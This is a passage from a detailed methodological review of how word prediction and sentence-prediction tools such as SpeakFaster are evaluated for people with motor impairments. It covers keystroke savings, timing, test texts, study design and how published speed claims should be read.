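The group compared people injured at different levels of the spinal cord. Fifteen had injuries at C4 or C5, high in the neck, and typed on an on-screen keyboard with a head tracker or a chin-operated trackball. Thirty had injuries at C6 to C8, could bend their wrists back far enough to use an ordinary keyboard, and typed about three times as fast. None regularly used prediction.

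In *The effect of word prediction settings (frequency of use)*, Pouplin, Roche and colleagues (2016) compared typing without prediction, typing with a six-word list in alphabetical order, and typing with a list that put frequent words first and learned new ones. Each condition lasted ten minutes. The speeds below are in words per minute.

| Injury level | No prediction | Alphabetical list | Frequent words first |
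|---|---|---|---|
| C4–C5 | 4.7 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| C6–C8 | 13.8 | 11.0 | 12.0 |

The better list made the slower group 47% faster and the faster group 13% slower than typing without it. The researchers suggest that the list's position also mattered. On an on-screen keyboard, the list is close to the keys, but people using an ordinary keyboard have to look up from their hands to find it.

Users would probably gain less at home, because the researchers had added the words of the test texts to the better list's dictionary. They also ran that condition on a different computer from the other two conditions.

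The published character counts may also be too low. With the better list, people in the slower group made about 398 selections in ten minutes, including 49 words picked from the list, but entered only 344 characters. Each pick should add several characters, so there should have been more characters than selections. The researchers may not have counted the letters that the software filled in. If so, both groups were faster with prediction than the table shows. The faster group picked 53 words in ten minutes, and three or four uncounted letters per pick would add roughly three to four words a minute, enough to turn their loss into a gain. The list-length study defines its character count the same way. An evaluator can avoid this ambiguity by computing entry rate from the finished text.

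Participants' own impressions are not a reliable guide to whether prediction made them faster. People in the faster group rated their speed higher with the better list than without it (7.1 against 6.0 on a ten-point scale), but Pouplin and colleagues found that they were slower with it. The slower group's ratings did not differ reliably between typing with and without prediction, although its measured speed rose by nearly half. The faster group did make fewer errors, about 12 in ten minutes with the better list compared with 18 without prediction. Some users may reasonably accept a small loss of speed in return for fewer errors.

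### Typists on phones

Phone typists gain least from prediction because each key takes them so little time. For *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed* (2020), Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze recruited 170 people online to copy short phrases on their own phones, and analysed data from 150 of them. Participants averaged 33 words a minute. Using predictions saved an average of 3.43 characters per phrase, but phrases took longer to type when people picked a predicted word. A picked word took about two seconds longer than the average word.

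That comparison is not a fair test of prediction, because the participants chose when to use it. The words they picked averaged seven letters, and longer words take longer to enter with or without prediction. Slow typists also use suggestions more than fast typists, so phrases with picks would be slower on average even if picking did not slow anyone down. A pick saved about five characters, or roughly 1.9 seconds of typing at the average speed, and came about one second after the previous keystroke, so a successful pick should save time. Part of the loss may come from the times people checked the list and did not find the word they wanted, which the one-second pause does not include.

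The same caution applies to a much larger study of 37,370 phone users, in which those who used suggestions typed more slowly on average. Quinn and Zhai's 2016 controlled comparison is better evidence. Of the keyboards they tested, the one that most often showed suggestions saved more keystrokes but produced the slowest typing.

Prediction quality also differs between these studies. Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) controlled it directly in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*. Participants copied phrases that were already stored in the software, so the researchers could control when the right word appeared among three suggestions. They set the suggestions so that someone who used them perfectly would save 10%, 50% or 90% of characters. Thirty-six people typed on a desktop computer, a tablet and a phone, and each person saw only one of the three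 levels.

Even the best suggestions did not help on the desktop computer, where people typed 76.5 words a minute without them. On tablets and phones, where people typed 30 to 35 words a minute, suggestions generally helped only at the 90% level, and mainly helped slower typists. At the 10% and 50% levels, participants achieved only about 15% of the available keystroke savings. They were more satisfied with more accurate suggestions, even when these did not make them faster.

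Roy and colleagues did not count selecting a prediction as a keystroke. If they had, their 90% savings would be about 70% by the formula in the previous section, for words averaging five characters including the space. The best large language model in Gaines and Vertanen's simulations saved 65%, and its average user would type far more slowly than Roy and colleagues' phone typists. Current software can therefore nearly reach the level of accuracy that barely helps a fast typist, and these slower users stand to gain much more from it.

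### List length and practice

A longer list of predictions is more likely to contain the right word but takes longer to read. Koester and Levine estimated in 1997 that each extra word adds about 150 milliseconds to the search. At that rate, checking fifteen words takes 1.5 seconds longer than checking five. The extra time could be worthwhile for a gaze typist who needs four seconds a key, but a phone typist could press three keys in that time.

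This may explain an early result that puzzled researchers. In 1993, Venkatagiri had one person without a disability type sentences while checking a fifteen-word list after every key. That person saved nearly 50% of keystrokes but typed no faster. By the break-even rule, each selection must have taken almost twice as long on average as it did without the list.

Pouplin and colleagues expected lists of six words to work best, but in both groups they found no difference in speed between lists of three, six and eight words. All three lists were in alphabetical order. The faster group typed more slowly with any list than without one, and the slower group's speed did not change. The faster group felt quicker with three words than with eight, though, and the slower group was more satisfied with eight words than the faster group was. This matches the result of Adhikary and colleagues' online experiment.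 For someone who finds every selection tiring, a longer list that saves keystrokes without slowing them down could still be an improvement.

In both French studies of settings, people had only five minutes' practice with the software before testing. The Garches group therefore ran a randomised trial of training, *Influence of training protocols on text input speed on a computer* (2019). It enrolled 42 people with injuries at C6 to C8, of whom 38 finished. One group had three 45-minute sessions a week with an occupational therapist for four weeks. Another practised at home with a written guide, and a control group had no training.

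After thirty days, the group trained by a therapist typed 9.1 characters a minute faster than the control group, or almost two words a minute. The home-practice group did no better than the control group. But even the therapist-trained group typed more slowly with prediction, averaging 13.5 words a minute with it and 14.7 without it, according to KPR's *In-person training improves assistive technology outcomes*, a summary by Koester's research firm. Participants made about 11 errors in ten minutes with prediction and 14 without.

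A month of supervised practice therefore does not seem to make prediction faster for people who can use an ordinary keyboard. The trial does not show whether it would do so for people with higher injuries, who had more to gain, or whether anyone would learn from a year of daily use to glance at the list only when it is likely to help.

### Searching for a good strategy

Users can choose when to look at the list, and a bad choice can cost more than a bad predictor. A rough rule follows from the same reasoning as the break-even formula. Let *p* be the chance that the wanted word is on the list now, and *s* the number of selections that picking it would save. A look is worthwhile if:

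*p* × *s* × time per key > time per look

The word "tomorrow" takes nine keystrokes, including the space. After the user types *to*, seven remain, and picking the word from the list takes one, so *s* is 6. For a phone typist who needs 0.26 seconds per key and 0.45 seconds per look, checking the list saves time on average if the chance that it holds "tomorrow" is at least 29%. For someone who needs 3.5 seconds per key and 1.2 seconds per look, the threshold is about 6%. Before the first letter of "my", *s* is only 2, so the thresholds rise to 87% and 17%.

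The table below gives the total time to enter "tomorrow" in three cases. In the middle column, the user types *to*, looks once and finds the word. In the last column, the user looks after *to*, *tom* and *tomo*, and finds it on the third look. The timings for the phone typist and the head-stick or splint typist come from published research. The slow keyboard typist's 2.08 seconds per key is a published figure for one disabled user, but the 1.2-second look time is borrowed from the typist in the row above.

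| User | Seconds per key, per look | Typing every letter | Found on first look (67% saved) | Found on third look (44% saved) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone typist | 0.26, 0.45 | 2.3 s | 1.2 s | 2.7 s |
| Skilled typist with a spinal cord injury | 0.60, 1.20 | 5.4 s | 3.0 s | 6.6 s |
| Slow keyboard typist | 2.08, 1.20 | 18.7 s | 7.4 s | 14.0 s |

On the third look, all three users save 44% of their keystrokes, and two of them lose time.

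Envelope analysis applies this arithmetic to every word in a set of test phrases and repeats it for many strategies. The result is a map of the speeds that a design allows, rather than a forecast for one user. Kristensson and Müllners (2021), in *Design and Analysis of Intelligent Text Entry Systems with Function Structure Models*, describe each strategy with three numbers: the shortest word for which the user bothers with predictions, how many letters they type before looking, and how many times they look before giving up. For each word, their program works as follows:

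1. If the word is shorter than the minimum, the simulated user types it in full.
2. Otherwise, they type the set number of letters and look at the list, which adds the time of one look.
3. If the word is there, they pick it, which adds the time of one key.
4. If not, they type another letter and look again, until they reach the limit on looks and type out the rest.

The program adds up the times, converts the total to words a minute and subtracts the speed of typing every letter. Kristensson and Müllners ran it on emails that people had typed on phones, using the phone typist's timings above. They tried 225 strategies, combining minimum word lengths of two to ten letters, zero to four letters before the first look, and one to five looks.

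With the same keyboard and language model, the typist was anywhere from 8.8 words a minute slower to 2.9 faster than without prediction, depending on the strategy for checking the word list. Every strategy that involved checking the list before typing a letter slowed the typist, and only those that waited for at least two letters gave any speed gain. The best strategy was to ignore the list for words shorter than six letters and otherwise type three letters before looking, which saved only 9.4% of keystrokes. Strategies that saved more than 40% slowed the typist. A developer who picked the design or instructions with the highest keystroke savings would have chosen one of the worst for speed.

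The program can also vary the accuracy of the predictions. Because it has the test phrase, it can replace some of the language model's lists with ones that contain the right word. As accuracy rises, the best strategy is to look at the list earlier and for shorter words. When the timings are changed so that a look takes longer relative to a key press, the user should wait longer before looking.

*Imperfect Surrogate Users* (Yang and Kristensson, 2023), a later analysis for AAC, simulated the skilled typist with a spinal cord injury from the table, who types 20 words a minute without help. Word prediction added between 0.02 and 4.5 words a minute, depending on the strategy. The largest gains came from looking at the predictions before the first letter or straight after it, and from ignoring words shorter than three to five letters. This strategy is nearly the opposite of the advice for the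 phone typist, although looking takes slightly longer for this user, relative to a key press.

The difference probably comes from how the two simulations treat the predictor. Yang and Kristensson assumed the prediction list had a 58% chance of containing the next word before the user typed any of it, and a 71% chance after each new letter. On those figures, 96% of words that do not begin a sentence appear by the second letter. Real misses are not independent. If a list lacks an unusual surname after the first letter, it will probably lack it after the second, and the user will keep searching the list without finding it. An evaluator who borrows the method should run a real language model on the test phrases, as Kristensson and Müllners did, instead of assuming a fixed chance.

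Envelope analysis does not show which strategy people will adopt. Koester and Levine could tell their participants when to look, but someone in conversation will not count letters. Kristensson and Müllners suggest building the strategy into the software, for example by hiding the list until the user has typed two letters. That would suit their phone typist but hold back the slow keyboard typist in the table, who should look almost at once, so the setting needs to match the user's timings. Yang and Kristensson estimate these timings from logs of each person's typing, and tried the method with eight people using an AAC system on a touchscreen. Their model also accounts for typing errors, interruptions and correct predictions that the user passes over, which earlier envelope analyses left out.

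## Choosing test texts, tasks and participants

Choosing a different test text, task or group of participants can change an evaluation's result, and sometimes reverse it, even when the software stays the same.

### Texts

Vertanen and Kristensson (2011), in *The Imagination of Crowds*, compared four language models on a simulated keyboard with five predictions. One was trained on telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, one on tweets, and one on messages that online workers invented while imagining they used an AAC device. The fourth was trained on tweets, blog posts and online discussions, filtered to keep sentences similar to the invented messages. The table shows each model's keystroke savings on four test texts.

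| Training text | Replies to imagined situations | Phrases from AAC specialists | Invented AAC messages | Telephone talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered mixture | 62.5% | 63.1% | 62.0% | 52.8% |
| Tweets | 60.9% | 61.9% | 59.3% | 54.9% |
| Telephone talk | 54.4% | 57.7% | 50.6% | 58.8% |
| Invented AAC messages | 52.7% | 52.8% | 57.6% | 42.9% |

A developer who tested only on telephone conversations would choose the telephone model. On the invented messages, a user of that model would press 30% more keys than with the filtered mixture (49.4% of the original keys instead of 38.0%). The telephone test is also small, with 59 sentences from three conversations.

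The last row shows how a shared origin for training and test texts can inflate a model's score. The model trained on invented messages had about 25,000 words of training text, a hundredth as much as the telephone model. It scored seven points higher than the telephone model on other invented messages but lower on the remaining texts. Vertanen and Kristensson used different workers for the training and test texts, but both groups had answered the same prompt.

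Testing every system on the same texts makes the comparison fair, because differences between texts can't be mistaken for differences between systems. In 1992 Higginbotham compared the keystroke savings of five assistive communication technologies on the same 20 written texts. However, a ranking on written texts may not hold for conversation.

Conversation by AAC users would be the best test text for a speech device, but it is private and scarce. *Adaptive Language Modeling for Word Prediction* (Trnka, 2008) describes a trade-off in which the most plentiful text, such as formal written English, is the least like AAC conversation. The most relevant text is what the user has said so far in the current conversation, which may be only a few sentences.

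Trnka measured how much a mismatch between training and test text reduces keystroke savings by testing one kind of model on Switchboard after training it on different texts. The simulation counted only words outside a core vocabulary, since many devices give common words their own buttons. Savings were 60.4% when the model had trained on other Switchboard conversations, 53.9% when it had trained on other spoken and written collections, and 59.8% when it had trained on both. The paper's technique, which favours training documents on the current topic, added 1.0 to 1.4 points. The choice of training text therefore made several times as much difference as the technique, and a user whose conversations resemble none of the training text can expect savings nearer 53.9%.

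Invented messages are a partial substitute for real ones. Vertanen and Kristensson collected 5,890 invented messages from 298 workers and compared them with published word counts from five nonspeaking adults who had used a typing aid for 14 days. The adults' 500 most common words made up 80% of their own text, 81% of the invented messages and 65% of a set of tweets. But the workers used "you" much more often than the adults did, probably because they assumed an AAC user would constantly be asking for help ("Can you change my sheets?"). They also wrote single messages rather than conversations, so the collection cannot be used to test software that uses what the other person has just said.

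Large language models may also have learned from the test text, since most of the collections researchers use to approximate AAC are online. Gaines and Vertanen therefore collected new messages from online workers and kept them private. They intend to share the messages only with researchers who agree not to post them online or send them to models hosted by others. An evaluator who types test phrases into a commercial assistant also risks letting models learn from those phrases.

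Their results also show how much the choice of text can affect comparisons between kinds of model. On phrases that people with ALS had recorded for later use, an n-gram model tuned to AAC-like text saved 62.2% of keystrokes, and a small LLM without extra training saved 61.9%. On one AAC user's presentations, the n-gram model saved 55.3% and the LLM 63.1%. An evaluator who tested only the recorded phrases would see no reason to replace the n-gram model.

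It is safest to report results for several texts separately instead of averaging them, and to include some of the intended user's own writing if they agree. Adapting the model to their earlier messages and testing it on later ones imitates real use. The simulation can run on the user's own device, so only the totals leave it.

### Copying and composing

Simulations need only a text, but experiments with people also need a task. In the established experiment, according to Vertanen and Kristensson (2014), 6 to 20 people use each typing method over several sessions, usually copying set phrases. Copying gives the evaluator a target text, so errors are easy to count. The character error rate is the number of characters someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the typed text into the target, divided by the target's length. Copying also removes the time people spend deciding what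 to say, which is why Trnka and colleagues chose it. They displayed the sentences instead of reading them aloud because participants might not know how to spell every word.

Having participants copy set phrases also has drawbacks. *Enhancing the Composition Task in Text Entry Studies* (Gaines, Kristensson and Vertanen, 2021) reports that the standard phrases average fewer than six words, whereas sentences posted from mobile devices average eleven. Fewer than 60% of people in an earlier study could remember a sentence of that length correctly. Leaving the sentence on the screen solves the memory problem but makes people look back and forth. This matters most for gaze typists, who have to stop typing whenever they look at the sentence.

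The standard phrases are also unusually easy to predict. Fewer than one in a thousand of their words fall outside a 100,000-word vocabulary, so the phrases hardly test whether someone can enter a surname or the name of a medicine. Frisch and colleagues want evaluations to check that users can enter whatever they want with an AAC system, including names, acronyms and passwords.

Participants can instead compose their own messages. In *Complementing Text Entry Evaluations with a Composition Task*, Vertanen and Kristensson found that online participants could invent messages quickly, with only a modest loss of speed. People tend to write simple sentences unprompted, but Gaines and colleagues showed that an evaluator can change this by asking. They had 16 students type on a smartwatch that corrected spelling automatically, and asked each to compose ten messages they expected the watch to get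 right and ten they expected it to get wrong.

| | Expected to be easy | Expected to be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Words outside the vocabulary | 2.4% | 13.3% |
| Letters locked against correction | 0.8% | 8.8% |
| Words a minute | 24.7 | 19.7 |
| Seconds per message, including thinking and retyping | 32.3 | 49.4 |

The hard messages included one about the god Bacchus and one about a warship, the USS Zumwalt. Such messages test whether a system's correction features work, but they don't represent what people normally write, so an evaluator should report results for hard and ordinary messages separately.

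A second group of 24 students composed messages just after finishing a copying experiment on a similar keyboard. They had copied ordinary phrases at 21.3 words a minute and phrases with rare words at 13.9. When composing, they wrote easy messages at 20.4 words a minute and hard ones at 16.7. Whether the words were common affected speed more than whether the students were copying or composing.

Timing rules also matter more when people compose text than when they copy it. Gaines and colleagues started timing at the first tap, which excludes planning before typing but includes pauses during it. If they had counted all the time except retyping, the first group's speed on easy messages would have been about 12 words a minute instead of 24.7. Researchers who compare copying with composing need to use the same timing rule for both.

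When participants compose their own messages, there is no target text, so the evaluator has to find out what they meant. One method has online workers correct each message and takes their corrections as the target, but workers can miss errors that leave a plausible sentence. Suppose a writer wants "tell Maeve I'm late" and the keyboard produces "tell Dave I'm late". A worker would count no errors, although two of the 19 characters in the intended message are wrong or missing, an error rate of 11%.

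Gaines and colleagues compared the workers' corrections with the writers' own versions of what they had meant to write. The first group of students retyped each intended message on a laptop, and the second dictated it to the experimenter, who could ask how to spell difficult words.

| | Error rate from the writer's account | Error rate from online workers |
|---|---|---|
| Retyped, easy messages | 3.7% | 2.7% |
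| Retyped, hard messages | 5.4% | 3.8% |
| Dictated, easy messages | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Dictated, hard messages | 1.5% | 0.8% |

The workers missed errors in every row. In the second group, they missed nearly half of the errors in the hard messages, which evaluators collect to study errors.

Asking writers to dictate or retype their intended message is difficult with AAC users. Someone who cannot speak clearly cannot dictate. Retyping a 25-character message takes about 72 seconds at 4.2 words a minute, the average for people moving a cursor over an on-screen keyboard, and about three minutes at the average scanning speed of 1.7. A scanning user would need about half an hour to retype ten messages. A faster method is to show the user the finished message straight away, ask whether each word is the one they wanted, and have them re-enter only the wrong ones. People with spinal cord injuries who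 speak without difficulty can dictate.

An evaluator can still compute keystroke savings for composed messages, using the finished message as the baseline. But people write different messages with and without prediction, and one set may happen to be more predictable. Running the simulated perfect user on each finished message shows how much of a difference in savings comes from the text. Systems that expand abbreviations tend to do worse on unscripted messages, so their tests should include some.

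### Slowed typists and the people the tool is for

Trnka and colleagues gave two reasons for slowing down people without disabilities instead of recruiting AAC users. Each AAC user's device has its own layout and software, and an experimental predictor would have to work with all of them. Many AAC users have also used word prediction on commercial devices, and may have learned to ignore the list if the predictions were bad.

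How much the second reason matters depends on the question. Old habits interfere when a researcher wants to know whether good predictions can make typing faster at all. But a clinic that wants to know whether its clients will type faster next month should include people with those habits, because its clients have them.

Kristensson and colleagues object that people pretending to have dexterity problems cannot reproduce the involuntary and idiosyncratic movements of actual users. A delay after each key slows every selection by the same amount but never makes a hand land on the wrong key. Such errors matter particularly for prediction. If each backspace deletes one character, removing an unwanted letter takes one backspace, while removing an unwanted "tomorrow" and its space takes nine. A delayed typist can also use the wait to find the next key, whereas a gaze typist has to keep looking at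 the current key until the dwell ends.

They concede that trials with real users can be very hard to run. Their own system, which retrieves sentences the user has typed before, might need six months of use before it had stored enough to help. Asking even one person and their family or assistant to change devices for that long might be unethical, so they explored the design through simulation.

Stand-ins can overstate or understate how much prediction speeds up writing. In Koester and Levine's study, prediction sped up the stand-ins but slowed down the experienced users. *Using Large Language Models to Accelerate Communication for Users with Severe Motor Impairments* (2023) reports a pilot of SpeakFaster, a system that expands initials into sentences, with 19 people who did not use AAC and typed on a phone by hand. They saved about as many actions as a simulation had predicted, but their typing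 speed changed little. Two gaze typists with ALS wrote 29 to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with traditional methods. The phone typists' results were a good guide to the number of actions saved but not to speed, as would be expected from the break-even formula. Stand-ins can therefore help find faults in the software and count selections, but the time per selection has to be measured with the people who will use it.

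The amount of practice matters for both groups. Treviranus, of the University of Toronto, argues that people should learn to operate their access equipment without thinking about it, as a fluent touch-typist uses a keyboard. Few experiments last long enough for that. On the scanning keyboard described earlier, which puts several letters on each key, twelve non-disabled people averaged 5.1 words a minute in their fifth block of typing. One who continued for five more blocks reached 9.3. Comparing a keyboard someone has used for years with one they have tried for an hour therefore biases the result against the new keyboard. Evaluators should plot speed by session and start comparing only when it has levelled off.

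### Alternating conditions within one person

Group averages can hide the result that matters to a particular user. In the French study of list settings, the better prediction list raised the typing speed of people with higher spinal injuries, the slower group, by nearly half, but it slowed down people with lower injuries. The average across all 45 participants would have been 10.8 words a minute without prediction and 10.3 with it.

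A single-case design avoids this by repeatedly comparing each person with themselves. In the alternating version, one person types with and without prediction every day, and a coin toss decides which comes first. The speeds below are invented for a gaze typist and given in words per minute.

| Day | Without prediction | With prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.1 | +1.1 |
| 2 | 4.4 | 5.2 | +0.8 |
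| 3 | 4.6 | 4.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 5.0 | +0.9 |
| 5 | 3.9 | 5.2 | +1.3 |
| 6 | 4.5 | 5.2 | +0.7 |

Prediction made this person 18% faster on average, with a total difference of 4.6 over the six days. A randomisation test gives the probability of a total at least that large arising by chance. If prediction had no effect, the person would have typed at the same two speeds each day whichever session had prediction, and only the coin toss would have decided the sign of each day's difference. Six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. Only two of them give a total of 4.6 or more, the one that occurred and the one in which day 3 is also positive, so the probability is 2/64, or about 3%. Four days would not be enough, because even gains on all four would have a probability of 1/16, or 6%.

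Testing both conditions on the same day keeps slow changes from distorting the comparison. Frisch and colleagues note that the abilities of people with ALS vary with fatigue and medication and decline as the disease progresses. An average from months of ordinary conversation, like the 8.1 words a minute of one of SpeakFaster's gaze typists, is a weaker baseline for a new tool, because the person's condition and the kind of messages may both have changed. Tossing a coin for the order means prediction comes second only about half the time, so tiredness within a day doesn't consistently count against it. The evaluator should also assign texts to the two conditions at random.

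Alternation works less well when one condition affects the other. A predictor that learns from everything its user types will improve even during the sessions without prediction, so the evaluator should stop it from learning during the trial. The evaluator cannot test sentence retrieval this way in the first weeks of use, because there are few stored sentences to retrieve. Once the user has built up a store, the evaluator can switch the suggestions off in randomly chosen sessions and compare those sessions with the others.

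The result applies to one person, which is what a therapist choosing that person's equipment needs. To learn who else might benefit, an evaluator can repeat the design with people who use different access methods and type at different speeds, and publish each person's results with their time per selection.

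## Scoring systems that predict whole sentences

Some software tries to predict the whole sentence a user has in mind, word for word. An evaluator can test it with the same target texts and alternating sessions as a word list, because there is still a right answer. But wrong predictions waste more time. Someone who checks a word list and doesn't find the word loses a second or so. A gaze typist who reads five wrong sentences may lose more than ten seconds, and then still has to enter the sentence another way. The score therefore depends heavily on how the evaluator treats sentences the software gets wrong.

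### Retrieving stored sentences

Kristensson and colleagues estimated that people could save 50 to 96% of keystrokes if their device offered them sentences they had typed before. The figure comes from envelope analysis, not from a trial with users. Their simulation works as follows:

1. The program picks a target from 500 stored sentences. These are invented AAC messages, standing in for the user's own.
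2. It types the target from the first letter. After each key, it searches the store for the words typed so far.
3. The search also uses two context tags, such as the place and the conversation partner, which the device attached to each sentence when it stored it.
4. When the target is among the four best matches, the program stops and counts the keys it has pressed.

The simplest of the three search methods gives each stored sentence points for every word it shares with the user's typing, with more points for rarer words. A word found in *n* of the 500 sentences is worth log(500/*n*) points, so "you" might be worth 1.6 (100 sentences) and "jacket" 5.5 (two sentences). Someone who types "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?" from the beginning narrows the search slowly, because the common words come first. Typing "jacket" first would narrow it faster, but if the sentence is not in the store,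 the user has typed a word in the wrong place.

Much of the keystroke savings comes from the tags. Fifteen place tags and fifteen person tags make 225 combinations. If all were equally common, each would fit about two of the 500 sentences, and the four suggestions would usually include the target before the user typed anything. Kristensson and colleagues made some tags much more common than others, so their simulated user still had to type a little.

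| Stored sentences | Context tags | Word prediction | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every target is in the store | Both right | Right 80% of the time | about 96% |
| Every target is in the store | None | Right 80% of the time | about 80% |
| Every target is in the store | Wrong half the time | None | above 70% |
| Half the targets are in the store | Both right | 80% for stored sentences, 20% for new ones | 40–60% |
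| No target is in the store | Both right | 20% | about 20% |

The top figure applies only if the user never says anything new. For a user who reuses a share *r* of their sentences, a rough estimate is *r* × 96% + (1 − *r*) × 20%. That gives 58% when half the sentences are repeats, within the simulated range, and 39% when a quarter are. The evaluator needs the user's reuse rate, which is easy to compute from a log by checking whether each sentence appears earlier in it. *SpeakFaster Observer* (Tomanek, Cave and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that collects such a log from a gaze typist with ALS, with his consent.

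Even the 20% for new sentences is generous, because a retrieved sentence counts as correct if its word error rate is 50% or less. Word error rate is calculated like character error rate, but in whole words. If a user wants to say "Can you bring my blue jacket tomorrow?", the sentence "Can you bring my soup tomorrow?" has a word error rate of 2/7, or 29%, and would pass. Kristensson and colleagues give a more favorable example, in which someone who wants to say "I want to go to school" might accept "Can I go to school". To save half the keystrokes on new sentences, they had to raise the permitted error rate to between 60% and 80%.

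The simulation also doesn't count the selection the user makes to choose the predicted sentence. At the published 96% savings, a 38-character sentence takes about 1.5 key presses, or 2.5 with this selection included. Counting it lowers savings by only three points, to 93%, but increases the user's selections by two thirds.

### How SpeakFaster reaches any sentence

Unlike retrieval, abbreviation expansion can help with a sentence the user has never typed, if the language model predicts accurately enough. PhraseWriter, an earlier system of this kind, used an n-gram model, and its users typed more slowly than on an ordinary phone keyboard because they often had to correct its predictions.

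In 2022, Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues showed in *Context-Aware Abbreviation Expansion Using Large Language Models* that a large language model could recover the exact sentence from its initials for more than 70% of replies to a conversation's opening line. Users could save up to about 77% of keystrokes on those sentences, but the saving over all sentences is lower. For example, if the model fails on the other 30%, and the user types seven initials before entering a 38-character sentence letter by letter, each of those sentences takes 45 keystrokes, a saving of −18%. The average saving over all sentences is then 0.7 × 77 − 0.3 × 18 ≈ 48%.

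SpeakFaster, which Google and the Team Gleason Foundation tested with users in 2021 and 2022, adds ways to recover from such failures. For the jacket sentence, the selections add up as follows:

1. If the seven initials are enough, the user picks the right sentence and the device speaks it, which makes 8 selections.
2. If a suggestion has one wrong word, such as "black" for "blue", selecting the sentence, the wrong word, its replacement and the speak button makes 11 selections.
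3. If no suggestion is close, the user presses a "Spell" button, selects an initial and types more of that word. With three extra letters, this makes 13 selections.
4. If the model still fails, the user spells out another word, and so on until they have spelled the whole sentence.

The last step always lets the user enter the sentence they want, whatever the model suggests. Doing so may take more selections than ordinary typing. If the initials stay in place and the user completes all seven words, the sentence takes about 40 selections, compared with 39 for typing it letter by letter and pressing the speak key.

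Users also have to learn to shorten a contraction such as "isn't" to a single letter and to keep commas. The model does not allow for typing errors in the initials. Users cannot go back to spelling once they have started replacing words, so they should replace words only when the rest of the sentence is right.

Cai and colleagues compared strategies for choosing between these routes by simulating a user who made no mistakes on dialogues written by online workers. Spelling out words until the sentence appeared saved 64.0% of keystrokes. Replacing a word whenever only one was wrong raised this to 65.7%, but replacing words when two were wrong lowered it to 64.7%. They counted every button press, including those that open the spelling and replacement modes. Counting only letters would have overstated the savings from every strategy.

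### What "57% more" means

For comparison, Cai and colleagues simulated a flawless user of Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, which predicts single words with an n-gram model. That user saved 48.2% of keystrokes. Their abstract describes the difference as "saving 57% more motor actions than traditional predictive keyboards", but the paper doesn't show how they calculated this figure, and it doesn't follow from the published savings.

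To see why, take 100 characters of text. The Gboard user makes 51.8 selections and the SpeakFaster user makes 34.3. There are four simple ways to compare them:

| Comparison | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in savings | 65.7 − 48.2 | 17.5 percentage points |
| How much more SpeakFaster saves | 65.7 / 48.2 | 36% more |
| How many fewer selections SpeakFaster needs | 34.3 / 51.8 | 34% fewer |
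| How many more selections Gboard needs | 51.8 / 34.3 | 51% more |

The paper's results section reports a relative advantage of 30 to 40%, which fits the second and third rows. SpeakFaster would have to save 75.7% of keystrokes to save 57% more than Gboard.

Google made a stronger claim when it publicised the work. *SpeakFaster* (Venugopalan and Cai, 2024) reported "57% fewer motor actions" than predictive keyboards, which would mean 22.3 selections per 100 characters, or savings of 78%. "More savings" compares the selections avoided, while "fewer actions" compares the selections still needed.

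The number of selections left is usually the most useful of these comparisons, because it is what the user still has to do. Relative savings can make a small improvement look large. If one system saves 2% and another saves 4%, the second saves twice as much, but the user makes only about 2% fewer selections with it. Relative savings are also meaningless when the baseline is negative. One of SpeakFaster's gaze typists had savings of −14% on his usual keyboard, because corrections took more keys than predictions saved, and 32% with SpeakFaster. His selections per 100 characters fell from 114 to 68, a reduction of 40%.

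The choice of baseline matters as much as how the savings are calculated. In Gaines and Vertanen's simulations, a tuned n-gram model that predicted single words saved 59.7% of keystrokes on average, and a small large language model saved 65.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with SpeakFaster's 65.7%, because the test texts and counting rules were different. But they suggest that much of SpeakFaster's advantage over Gboard comes from a better language model, and that a good word predictor would narrow the gap. SpeakFaster could also use the other person's messages, which Gboard's n-gram model could not. Without them, SpeakFaster still beat Gboard, but by much less.

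### Nineteen phone typists

Before testing SpeakFaster with people who type by gaze, Cai and colleagues tested it with 19 people without disabilities, who typed on a tablet. Nine used one finger and ten typed as they liked. Each person took part in ten scripted dialogues, copying their lines from the screen, and five unscripted ones, replying to an experimenter. In each group of five dialogues, they used Gboard for the first and last and SpeakFaster for the middle three, so that improvement with practice would affect both conditions about equally.

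| | Scripted dialogues | Unscripted dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Change in keystroke savings, compared with Gboard | +56 points | +45 points |
| Change in words a minute | +2.5 | −3.5 |
| Relative change in speed | 13% faster | 10% slower |

Both relative speed changes are uncertain by about 25 percentage points either way, so neither shows a reliable gain or loss. The gap between scripted and unscripted dialogues is reliable, however. In unscripted dialogues, people must turn their sentence into initials while also deciding what to say. The average pause between keys was 52% longer with SpeakFaster than with Gboard on scripted dialogues, and 87% longer on unscripted ones.

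Venugopalan and Cai report the 56 and 45 as SpeakFaster's keystroke savings, but the paper gives them as gains over Gboard. In simulation, SpeakFaster saved 65.0% of keystrokes on the scripted sentences, and most people saved less than the simulation predicted. If they gained 56 points over Gboard, they can have saved no more than about 9% with Gboard. The simulated user, who never missed a word suggestion, saved 48.2% with Gboard. The gain in practice was therefore about three times as large as in simulation, mainly because real typists hardly used the word suggestions.

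Simulated keystroke savings correlated with actual savings at 0.91 for scripted sentences and 0.64 for unscripted ones. Some unscripted sentences took more selections than typing every letter would have, because people made mistakes or changed their minds. Scripted sentences also favoured SpeakFaster because they came from the kind of dialogue its models had trained on. The simulated savings of 52.7% on sentences people composed themselves are probably the better guide to ordinary use.

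Cai and colleagues found no reliable difference in accuracy between Gboard and SpeakFaster. In the one-finger group, word error rates were 1.6% with Gboard and 2.5% with SpeakFaster. For the others, they were 4.0% with Gboard and 2.9% with SpeakFaster. These rates cover only the scripted dialogues, where there was a target text to compare against.

### Two gaze typists

Both participants with ALS had typed by gaze for at least ten years. The first practised with SpeakFaster for 4.1 hours over two days, then did the same dialogues as the phone typists. His speed rose from 4.05 to 6.54 words a minute (61%) on scripted dialogues and from 4.37 to 6.38 (46%) on unscripted ones. The unscripted result comes from only 15 sentences, nine of them typed with SpeakFaster. If SpeakFaster made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 43% of the time.

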